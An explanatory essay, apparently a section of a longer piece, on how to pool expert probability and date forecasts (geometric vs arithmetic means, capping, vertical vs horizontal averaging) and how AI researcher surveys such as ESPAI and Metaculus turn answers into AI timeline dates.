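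Another objection was that the method treats each person's answers to the six steps as independent. Suppose one person gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which have an arithmetic mean of 47%. If a computer instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, all six come from the second person in only one draw out of 64, and the arithmetic mean falls to 2.6%. Mixing the answers this way gives too little weight to the possibility that one person is right about all six steps.

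When a commenter asked about this, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead.

| Results included in the average | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The choice of mean changes the estimates more than the independence assumption does. Switching to the arithmetic mean raises them by a factor of six or more, while keeping each person's answers together, instead of treating them as independent, raises them by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Sevilla, however, considered independence the essay's main problem and the geometric mean a minor issue.

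Sevilla would have taken the geometric mean of the respondents' overall estimates. Bates had also asked for those estimates directly, and their geometric mean was 23.2%, ten times the figure from multiplying each person's answers for the six steps. This is probably because multiplying the answers produced a much smaller risk for some respondents than they would have stated themselves, and very small values pull the geometric mean down sharply.

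The 18.7% estimate also used the geometric mean of odds, but for each step separately. The arithmetic means of the six steps multiply to only 9.7%. So the geometric mean nearly doubled the estimate when Bates applied it before multiplying, and cut the estimate to a sixth when applied afterwards.

The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 in a similar contest held by another funder, Open Philanthropy. Schukraft cautions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

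### Do people mean their tiny numbers?

The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to the difference between one in a million and one in a billion, which makes sense only if forecasters can tell such small probabilities apart.

Ord imagined two surveyors who inspect a holiday rental. One says it has a 50% chance of collapsing each night, and the other says the chance is one in ten trillion. Ord would not sleep there, even though the geometric mean is only about one in 3 million. A critic replied that neither number is believable. A building with a 50% chance of collapse would look like a ruin, and the second forecast implies that a collapse is unlikely even over 100 million years. The critic would ignore both surveyors and ask how often such rentals collapse.

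Ord answered that scientists often do report numbers like these. They build a model, calculate a probability of one in a trillion, and report it without allowing for a mistake in the model. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious error. If it does, the true risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, or 100,000 times the calculated figure.

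But there is reason to take an extreme probability seriously if the forecaster would bet a lot of money at those odds, or has a good log score after many extreme forecasts. Another suggestion in the debate was to interview the specialists, show the transcripts to experienced forecasters, and pool the forecasters' probabilities instead. That seems sensible when the specialists know the subject well but aren't used to giving probabilities.

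The wording of a question can also produce tiny numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and published the results in 2023. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, the median was one in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times as high as the second.

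The respondents were members of the public, not the experts and superforecasters in the institute's tournament, so the result doesn't show that AI researchers would change their answers as much. The cause of the change is also unclear. One commenter thought the format caused it, because people associate "1 in X" with lotteries and percentages with things like elections. Another suspected the examples, which may have led people to think of very small numbers.

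Either way, many people evidently have no settled view about whether the risk is nearer to one in 20 or one in 15 million. If two people answer different versions of the question, and each gives the median answer for that version, the arithmetic mean of their answers is 2.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about one in 17,000. A few very low answers like this affect the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. But if everyone answers the "1 in X" version, the arithmetic mean can also fall sharply, as the median did in the experiment. Averaging cannot correct for a question format that changes nearly everyone's answer.

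### Trimming and capping

Trimming means dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averaging the rest. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, did this when estimating nuclear risk. For each part of the question, the group dropped the highest and lowest of seven forecasts and took the geometric mean of the other five.

Trimming works well in the lottery example. Dropping one forecast from each end removes the 10% forecast and leaves eight forecasts of one in 100 million. But suppose nine outsiders say 10% and one well-informed insider says 0.1%. Trimming then removes the insider's forecast and leaves a pooled forecast of 10%. Anyone who trims is therefore assuming that a lone extreme forecast is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of knowledge.

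Dropping extreme answers can also change the result a great deal. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step at a commenter's request, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Capping keeps every forecaster but moves extreme forecasts to a limit. The limit can depend on the group's forecasts. Sevilla, for example, suggested raising forecasts below the 5th percentile to the 5th and lowering those above the 95th to the 95th. The limit can also be a fixed number. Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% so that their odds could be averaged, reasonably assuming that nobody meant complete certainty. But Bates left other answers unchanged, so a respondent who said 99.9% counted as more certain than one who said 100%.

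A cap keeps one expert's zero from forcing the geometric mean to zero, but the choice of cap may determine the answer. If one expert says 10% and the other says zero, a cap of 1% gives a geometric mean of 3.2%, a cap of 0.1% gives 1.04%, and a cap of one in a million gives 0.033%. These figures match the table at the start of this section because the cap replaces the second expert's forecast.

The effect is smaller in a larger group, but it doesn't disappear. If nine people say 10% and one says zero, the geometric mean is 8.0% with a cap of 1%, 6.5% with a cap of 0.1%, and 1.7% with a cap of one in a billion. The arithmetic mean is between 9% and 9.1% in all three cases. Taking the geometric mean of a survey of AI researchers also requires choosing a cap, since some respondents answer 0% or 100%. Anyone who publishes a geometric mean should state the cap and show how the result changes with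 a different one.

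## How should forecasts of a date be averaged?

Many forecasts about advanced AI are dates, but the methods described so far pool the probabilities of an event, so they don't apply directly to dates. People can average the probabilities that experts give for the same year, or average the years that experts give for the same probability. The two results can be decades apart.

Each forecast can be drawn as a cumulative curve, with years from now on the horizontal axis and the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by then on the vertical axis. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. It reaches 50% at the forecaster's median date, which means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before that date as after it.

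### Two experts and five pooled forecasts

Suppose two experts each think that the event has the same chance of happening in every year until it happens. The early expert puts this chance at about 12.9% a year, which makes the median date 5 years from now. The late expert puts it at about 1.5% a year, for a median of 45 years. If m is an expert's median, the probability that the event has happened within t years is

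F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

The chance that the event still hasn't happened halves every 5 years in the early expert's forecast and every 45 years in the late expert's.

Vertical averaging starts with a year. You draw a vertical line there, read off each expert's probability, and average the probabilities. Horizontal averaging starts with a probability, such as 50%. You draw a horizontal line at that height, read off the year in which each expert's curve crosses it, and average the years. Statisticians call these years quantiles, so they also call the method quantile averaging. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, write the two methods for n experts as

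vertical: F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

horizontal: F⁻¹(p) = (F₁⁻¹(p) + … + Fₙ⁻¹(p)) / n

where F⁻¹(p) is the year in which a curve reaches probability p.

Horizontal averaging turns medians of 5 and 45 years into a pooled median of 25 years. Vertical averaging gives about 12.5 years, because the early expert puts the probability that the event has happened by then at 82.4% and the late expert puts it at 17.6%, which average to 50%. Two people could therefore report 25 years and 12 or 13 years from the same pair of forecasts, and both could truthfully say they had taken a simple average.

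The vertical median is earlier because the early expert's curve rises quickly. The early expert gives a 97% chance that the event happens by year 25, and the late expert gives 32%. Anyone who trusts the two equally should give about 64%, so that person's median is well before year 25.

Either direction can also use a geometric mean. The table shows how many years each pooled forecast takes to reach three probabilities.

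| Forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert | 0.8 | 5 | 17 |
| Late expert | 6.8 | 45 | 149 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities (vertical) | 1.4 | 12.5 | 104 |
| Geometric mean of odds (vertical) | 2.2 | 12.5 | 34 |
| Arithmetic mean of years (horizontal) | 3.8 | 25 | 83 |
| Geometric mean of years (horizontal) | 2.3 | 15 | 50 |
| Geometric mean of density curves | 1.4 | 9 | 30 |

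The last row uses density curves, which show how much probability an expert gives to each moment rather than the total up to that moment. You multiply the two curves, take the square root, and rescale the result so that it adds up to 100%. This is the normalized geometric mean from the weather example, with moments in time in place of sun, cloud and rain. For these two experts, it gives a constant chance of about 7.4% a year and a median of 9 years. The late expert's probability for distant years nearly disappears, because the early expert gives those years almost none and the method multiplies the two.

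This method and the geometric mean of odds give different forecasts because they divide the future into different sets of outcomes. The odds for year 20 compare only two outcomes, "within 20 years" and "later", while a density curve has a separate value for every moment. The arithmetic mean gives the same forecast whether people average the density curves or the cumulative curves.

### Why the two vertical methods share a median

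With two experts, the arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds reach 50% at the same time, whatever the shape of the curves. If the experts' probabilities for some year are p and q, the arithmetic mean is 50% when p + q = 1. Then q = 1 − p, so the experts' odds are p / (1 − p) and (1 − p) / p. The product of these odds is 1, so their geometric mean is also 1, which is a probability of 50%.

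The argument also works in reverse. If the product of the odds is 1, then

pq = (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + pq

and therefore p + q = 1.

With three experts this is no longer true. For example, probabilities of 99%, 30% and 21% have an arithmetic mean of 50%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 69%.

Even with two experts, the pooled curves agree only where they cross 50%. At year 5, the experts say 50% and 7.4%, so the arithmetic mean is about 29% and the geometric mean of odds gives 22%. At year 45, they say 99.8% and 50%, so the arithmetic mean is 75% and the geometric mean of odds gives 96%. The difference between the methods matters most for the distant future. The late expert gives a 21% chance that the event will take more than a century, which the arithmetic mean reduces to 11% and the geometric mean of odds reduces to about one in 2,000.

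This last figure depends on the early expert being 99.9999% sure that the event will happen within a century. Someone who says "about five years" may never have thought about year 100. The near-certainty comes from assuming that the yearly chance never changes, and a differently shaped curve could change it a great deal.

The geometric mean of odds breaks down more easily for dates than for single events. On a yes-or-no question, only some forecasters give extreme probabilities. A cumulative curve usually starts near 0% and ends near 100%, so almost every forecaster gives extreme probabilities for some years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that this made the method unusable on a large survey of AI researchers. For nearly every year, many respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, which forced the pooled forecast to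 0% or 100%.

### The geometric mean of years

The geometric mean of 5 and 45 years is 15 years, the square root of 5 × 45. It makes sense if forecasters' errors are proportional to the length of the wait. Suppose the event is 15 years away, and one expert gives an estimate three times too short, 5 years, while another gives one three times too long, 45 years. The geometric mean of their estimates is correct. The arithmetic mean is 25 years, because the high estimate is 30 years too long and the low one is only 10 years too short.

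Proportional errors correspond to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If both experts had lognormal curves with medians of 5 and 45 years and the same spread in logarithms, vertical averaging would also give a median of 15 years, because at year 15 the early expert's probability would be as far above 50% as the late expert's was below it. In the example, vertical averaging gives 12.5 years instead because constant yearly chances produce curves of a different shape.

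The drawback of the geometric mean of years is that it depends on the day people start counting from. Suppose the experts made their forecasts at the start of 2026, so their medians are 2031 and 2071.

| Years counted from | Experts' answers in years | Pooled date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15 and 55 | 2045 |
| 2026 | 5 and 45 | 2041 |
| 2030 | 1 and 41 | 2036 |
| Year 0 of the calendar | 2031 and 2071 | 2051 |

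The arithmetic mean is 2051 in every row. The geometric mean of the calendar years is almost the same (2050.9), because 2031 and 2071 differ by only 2%. Counting years from today is fairly natural, since nobody is forecasting an event in the past, but the geometric mean then depends on when the experts are asked. If both experts kept the same dates from 2026 to 2030, the pooled date would move more than four years earlier. Anyone comparing surveys from different years would have to separate this effect from real changes of opinion. If even one person answers "zero years", because they think the event is already possible, the geometric mean is zero.

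The vertical average also changes as time passes, but for a better reason: each year without the event is evidence for the expert who expects a longer wait, as in Ord's example of an institution that might fail. After ten such years, experts who started with equal weights should have weights of 23% and 77%. If they keep the same yearly chances, the pooled median is then about 29 years away. Someone who took a fresh equal-weight average every year would still get 12.5 years, no matter how many years had passed without the event.

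### "A million years" and "never"

The number of years until an event can't be less than zero but has no upper limit, so a single huge answer can dominate the arithmetic mean. If nine people say 10 years and one says a million, the mean is 100,009 years.

This happens in real surveys. In the 2023 data that Adamczewski analysed, AI researchers estimated how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

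With the geometric mean, nine answers of 10 years and one of a million give about 32 years, a much more sensible result. But if someone answers "never", the number of years is infinite and neither mean exists. Leaving out such answers makes the pooled date too early, because it removes only people who expect a long wait. Replacing "never" with a large number makes the result depend on the number chosen. If the tenth person's answer counts as a thousand, a million or a billion years, the geometric mean is 16, 32 or 63 years.

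Vertical averaging can include a forecast of "never" by treating it as a probability of 0% for every year. Suppose nine experts each forecast a constant yearly chance of the event, with a median of 10 years, and a tenth says "never". The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 45% at year 10, reaches 50% a little before year 12, and levels off at 90%. The remaining 10% is the pooled probability that the event never happens.

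Many forecasters hold a milder version of this view. Someone who sees a 30% chance that the event will never happen has a curve that levels off at 70%. That person has no year for 80%, so horizontal averaging cannot be done at that probability. Taylor and Meng point out a related problem with any flat stretch in a curve, where many years match the same probability and it is unclear which to use.

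The median works for all of these answers, because "never" ranks last and its distance from the others doesn't matter. Unlike either mean, the median also gives the same curve whether it is taken over the experts' probabilities for each year or over their years for each probability. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) showed that this holds under certain conditions.

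To see why, choose a year t and a probability p. An expert gives the event at least probability p by year t exactly when the expert's year for p is no later than t. So the number of experts at or above p on the vertical line equals the number at or before t on the horizontal line, and either both are majorities or neither is. With an odd number of experts, the two medians therefore trace the same curve.

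With an even number of answers, the usual convention is to take the point halfway between the two middle ones, which can break this property. The median of two numbers is their mean, so for the early and late experts the halfway point is 25 years in one direction and 12.5 years in the other. If a third expert with a constant yearly chance and a median of 20 years joins them, the pooled median is that expert's curve in both directions. In a survey with hundreds of answers, the two middle ones are usually close enough that the direction makes little difference.

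Adamczewski chose the median for this convenience, and had very low confidence that it was better than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. The median can hide the views of a large minority. If 51 of 100 researchers were certain that the event would happen within 20 years and 49 said "never", the median probability for year 20 would be 100%, while the arithmetic mean would be 51%. The median is a reasonable description of the middle of the field, but it is a poor forecast when opinion is split into two camps.

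### Vertical averages are wider

Vertical and horizontal averaging also differ in how much uncertainty they leave in the pooled forecast. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) showed that the two arithmetic averages have the same mean but that the horizontal one has a lower variance. For the early and late experts, both pooled forecasts have a mean of 36 years, but the standard deviation is 54 years with vertical averaging and 36 years with horizontal. The mean is later than the medians (12.5 years for vertical averaging and 25 for horizontal) because there is a small chance of a very long wait.

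Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains the difference with a formula:

variance of the vertical average = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

The last term measures how far apart the experts' forecasts are. Horizontal averaging leaves it out, and the variance of its pooled forecast never exceeds the average of the experts' variances.

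For example, suppose two experts' forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of 3 years, one centered on 2035 and the other on 2075. Horizontal averaging gives a bell curve centered on 2055 with the same standard deviation. It gives the event a 95% chance of happening between 2049 and 2061, a period that both experts practically rule out. If the second forecast were centered on 2175, the pooled forecast would be just as narrow. Vertical averaging gives two separate humps, around 2035 and 2075, and a standard deviation of about 20 years.

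A narrow forecast is sometimes appropriate. If the experts are estimating the same thing and differ only through random error, averaging should cancel the errors, and the two humps of a vertical average would exaggerate the uncertainty. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, reports that Busetti found in 2017 that horizontal averaging did better than both linear and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases. Horizontal averaging also works well for filling a gap between two forecasts. In Cooke's example, experts estimate how widely a pollutant will have spread 10 km and 20 km downwind, and an analyst needs a forecast for 15 km. The uncertainty at 15 km should be between the other two, but a vertical average could be more uncertain than the 20 km forecast.

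### Which is better calibrated?

The answer depends partly on whether the individual forecasts are calibrated. If they are, vertical averaging makes the pooled forecast too wide. But the widening helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow, as Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) point out in *Combining predictive distributions*. Horizontal averaging does not correct overconfidence that all the forecasters share.

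The evidence is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both methods on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation, and horizontal averaging did better. Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison with data up to 2023 and added three European series. On a score that adds up the Brier score over every possible cut-off value, horizontal averaging was 1.4% better for US inflation but between 0.2% and 2.9% worse for the other four series, so its advantage seems to have been specific to the earlier data.

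Cooke found a much larger difference in the 49 studies from the earlier test of the classical model. A statistical test at the usual 5% level rejected the horizontal average as inaccurate in 28 studies, and the equally weighted vertical average in only 2. The horizontal averages were usually too narrow. Most of the experts were themselves overconfident or otherwise inaccurate, since only 140 of the 530 would have passed the same test. But the horizontal average was about twice as informative as the vertical one, and the two methods had nearly the same average combined score, 0.14 and 0.15.

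Forecasts of Covid deaths in the United States are harder to interpret. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, pooled forecasts that research teams had made one to four weeks ahead for the country, its states and Washington, D.C. On average, the ranges meant to have a 95% chance of containing the death count were 706 deaths wide with vertical averaging and 377 with horizontal. Horizontal averaging was better calibrated at most probability levels, yet it scored about 4.5% worse across the 52 places. One possible reason is that the calibration figures combine all the places, so forecasts too high in one state can cancel out forecasts too low in another. For the national total, horizontal averaging scored 12% better.

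On a slightly longer run of the same data, Taylor and Meng found that the median scored about 2% better than the vertical average, while the horizontal average scored 5% worse. They also averaged along slanted lines, a compromise between the two directions. With the angle chosen from past results, this scored less than 1% better than the vertical average.

Vertical averaging did well on Covid projections that looked months ahead. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, checked these projections in the weeks when their assumptions about vaccines and new variants had roughly held. A typical model's 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases only about 40% of the time. The ranges from a vertical average that dropped the highest and lowest values were still too narrow, but they contained the actual number 79% of the time. This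 average also scored better than the median.

### Choosing without a track record

Nobody can yet test these methods on long-range AI forecasts. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that when past results can't show which method is better, the choice should depend on why the forecasters disagree. If they have different theories and any of them could be right, the disagreement reflects real uncertainty, and vertical averaging keeps it. If each forecast is a noisy estimate of the same thing, horizontal averaging removes the noise.

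They tested this on a simulated epidemic, using four models with different assumptions about how easily the disease spreads. In one version, immunity wore off in two of the models and lasted in the other two. The total number of cases would tend to be between 1,500 and 2,000 if immunity wore off, and between 500 and 1,000 if it lasted. Horizontal averaging produced a forecast with one of its peaks between 1,000 and 1,500, a range that was unlikely under either assumption, and vertical averaging scored better in 84% of the simulated outcomes. The models' forecasts of the size of the epidemic's peak differed mainly because of the rate of spread, and whether immunity wore off hardly mattered. For these forecasts, horizontal averaging scored better 71% of the time when the true rate was the average of the models' rates.

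Forecasts of advanced AI look more like the dispute about immunity, because researchers who trust different models of progress aren't making noisy estimates of a date halfway between theirs. Vertical averaging with the arithmetic mean therefore seems the better default, especially since experts' ranges in other fields are often too narrow. The averaged range could still be too wide if much of the disagreement comes from carelessness or from the wording of the questions.

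The choice of method also affects decisions about the near future. The early expert gives the event a 12.9% chance of happening in the next year, and the late expert gives it 1.5%. Vertical averaging gives 7.2%, while averaging the years gives 2.7%. But if there is an even chance that the early expert is right, the probability must be at least half of 12.9%, or about 6.5%. A government that used the 2.7% figure to plan for next year would then be preparing for less than half the risk.

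## How do surveys turn AI timeline answers into one date?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the best-known source of pooled dates for advanced AI. AI Impacts, a small research project, runs it among people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results, from answers given in December 2024. The pooled forecast gives a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation is 2098.

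AI Impacts calls the first milestone high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the second full automation of labor (FAOL). Both are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

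The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. But AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026, and the answers can't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

### From three answers to one curve

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a smooth cumulative curve to each person's three points, then took the arithmetic mean of everyone's probabilities for each year (vertical averaging). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) describes this method.

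The curves came from the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. Two numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, determine each curve. The probability density at t years from now is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

When k is 1, the event has the same chance of happening every year, as in the forecasts of the early and late experts in the last section. A higher k makes the event less likely in the first few years. A k of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fit the three answers above well, giving 10% by year 5, 50% by year 20 and 88% by year 50.

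The pooled HLMI curve from 2023 reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The FAOL curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. Grace and colleagues drew a narrow 95% confidence band around each pooled curve. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not the range of expert opinion. It was narrower than in 2022 because more people answered, not because they agreed more.

### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

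Half of the respondents got a fixed-probabilities version, which asked how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got a fixed-years version, which asked for the chance that the milestone would happen within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled forecast would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either version.

The fixed-years version, which asks people for probabilities, produces much later dates. For HLMI in 2023, the pooled 50% point was 34 years away in that group and 17 years away among people who gave years. AI Impacts averaged the two groups' curves to get the published date of 2047, 24 years away. If it had used only one version, the headline date would have been about 2040 or about 2057.

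The pattern also appears for single occupations. In the fixed-years version, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities version, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has established why this happens. One plausible reason is that asking about 40 years from now makes 40 years seem like a reasonable time to wait.

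The 17-year gap between the two versions is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. Both surveys used both versions, though, so the gap doesn't explain the shift. Grace and colleagues also point out that even the group that gave later dates in 2023 expected a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. So ESPAI is better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of the exact year.

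The 2116 date for FAOL is also weak because it relies partly on extrapolation. In the fixed-years version, respondents estimated the chance of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years, so the last year they considered was 2073, and their average answer for that year was only about 25%. Their part in the 2116 date therefore comes from gamma curves that run more than 40 years past 2073.

### Asking about tasks or about occupations

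The difference between the two milestones is harder to explain. In every survey, the pooled date for FAOL has been more than 50 years later than the one for HLMI. But an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why people gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They note two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who answered the FAOL question had also just forecast the automation of four specific occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they thought would be among the last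 to go. Thinking about the hardest case first may well have led them to give a later date.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines could do every task better. But both questions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. The review also suggests that respondents weren't thinking carefully about the questions, an explanation that fits the facts at least as well.

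Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because a single area could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

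### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reprocessed the 2023 answers with two main changes. The first was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the answers. More people had answered about HLMI (1,714 against 774), so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give both wordings equal weight. The second was to take the median of the curves instead of the arithmetic mean.

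| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, arithmetic mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, arithmetic mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are Adamczewski's reruns of the original method, which is why the FAOL date is 2110 instead of the published 2116.

The year 2843 is correct, and it is so late because a minority of respondents can hold down an arithmetic mean. If slightly more than a fifth of them give FAOL almost no chance by some year, the mean for that year can't reach 80%, however sure everyone else is. A minority of that size can't by itself keep the median below 80%.

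Both the definition and the average change in the table, but their effects can be roughly separated. When two groups of answers have equal weight, the arithmetic mean of all the answers is halfway between the two groups' means. In 2048, the HLMI mean is just over 50% and the FAOL mean is just under 20%, so the combined mean is about 35%, while the combined median is 20%. In 2110, the two means are 80% and 50%, so the combined mean is 65%, although the combined median passed 80% seven years earlier.

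By the same reasoning, the combined mean crosses 50% in the 2070s, close to the median's 2073. Nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes from including the FAOL answers. Switching to the median mainly narrows the forecast, making the 20% date later and the 80% date earlier.

Adamczewski saw this narrowing for HLMI, FAOL and all four specific occupations. The raw FAOL answers show why it happens. For 20 years ahead, the mean answer was 12% and the median was 2%, because a few people gave high probabilities and most gave tiny ones. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves cluster near 0% and near 100%. By 2500, most of the curves are close to 100%, but a sizeable minority still lower the mean.

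Adamczewski was more confident about combining the HLMI and FAOL definitions into one headline date than about using the median. One argument for combining them is that AI Impacts already averages over the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions, which also disagree badly. Another is that readers will remember only one date and, given both, mostly choose the one for HLMI. The argument against is that the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions share a definition, whereas respondents may have understood HLMI and FAOL as different events. If they did, the combined median of 2073 does not estimate when either event will happen.

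The median seems harder to defend for planning. A quarter of the respondents gave the milestone more than a 60% chance by 2048, and a government that relied on the median's 20% would largely be ignoring them. Adamczewski's chart shows that the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Part of that spread comes from the wording of the questions rather than disagreement between people.

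Adamczewski also recommends giving two points on the curve instead of one year, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is good advice whichever average someone prefers, because a single 50% date can look like a prediction that the event will happen that year.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds because so many answers were 0% or 100%. In the fixed-years version, the median answer for the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within 10 years was 0%. More than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance that the job of retail salesperson would be automatable within 50 years.

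Fitting curves adds more extreme probabilities, and computers store those near 0 more precisely than those near 1. A computer can store a probability of one in a billion billion, but it rounds one minus that number to exactly 1. An optimist's curve therefore reaches exactly 100% at a point where an equally confident pessimist's curve is still slightly above zero.

The method works only with a cap on extreme answers. Suppose four of ten respondents say 0%, three say 30% and three say 100%.

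| Method | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 39% |
| Geometric mean of odds, capped at 10% and 90% | 38% |
| Geometric mean of odds, capped at 1% and 99% | 33% |
| Geometric mean of odds, capped at 0.1% and 99.9% | 28% |

In this example, the arithmetic mean is close to a geometric mean that treats every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. Adamczewski found roughly the same for the real HLMI and FAOL answers. These limits seemed extreme to Adamczewski because half of the respondents had to say when the chance would reach 10% and 90%, and it would be odd to ask for those figures and then distrust anything beyond them.

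That is a fair criticism only if people mean their extreme answers, and many who type 0% into a survey form probably don't.

### The fitted curves hardly matter

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points exactly. Some of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which raises the odds by a factor of several hundred.

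Some fits were poor because the original analysis measured error as the squared difference between probabilities, so a miss of five percentage points counted the same at 50% as at 99%. When a curve couldn't match all three points, it often matched two and missed the third. Adamczewski thought more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

Adamczewski tried a measure based on the log score, several other families of curves, and a flexible curve that passes through all three points. None changed the pooled forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Critics of the 2047 date would have a stronger case against the wording of the questions than against the curve fitting.

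### Other groups, other rules

Other widely quoted dates come from different pooling rules, people and milestones. Each date below is the latest available.

| Forecast | Date of answers | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus | Feb 2026 | AI that passes four tests, one involving robotics | 2033 |
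| ESPAI, HLMI | Dec 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | Apr to May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| ESPAI, FAOL | Dec 2024 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the AI 2025 survey together. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports 421 respondents. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the pooled date is the median of the forecasters' individual medians. This is also the date when the median of all the curves crosses 50%, so the method is Adamczewski's applied at a single point. The pooled date doesn't show how unsure the forecasters were.

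These forecasters were about right on AI's benchmark scores in 2025. The AI Futures Project writes that this would "naively" put human-level AI on track for 2030. However, respondents with medians later than 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those with earlier ones, so the results give no reason to prefer the early dates. The respondents were also probably not typical of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written jointly with the two organisers, describes the survey as tracking something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress surges.

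Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. People can change their forecasts at any time, so the date follows the news more closely than a yearly survey can. In 2020 the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 50 years away. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, and both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier.

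80,000 Hours finds the Metaculus definition both too strict and too lenient. It requires robotic skills that an excellent remote worker would not need, but it doesn't require carrying out long projects or coming up with new scientific ideas. Forecasts using this definition still differ widely. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance by 2048, 19 years later than the date Metaculus gave in 2026. Some of the gap reflects when the forecasts were made, since the superforecasters answered before the release of ChatGPT.

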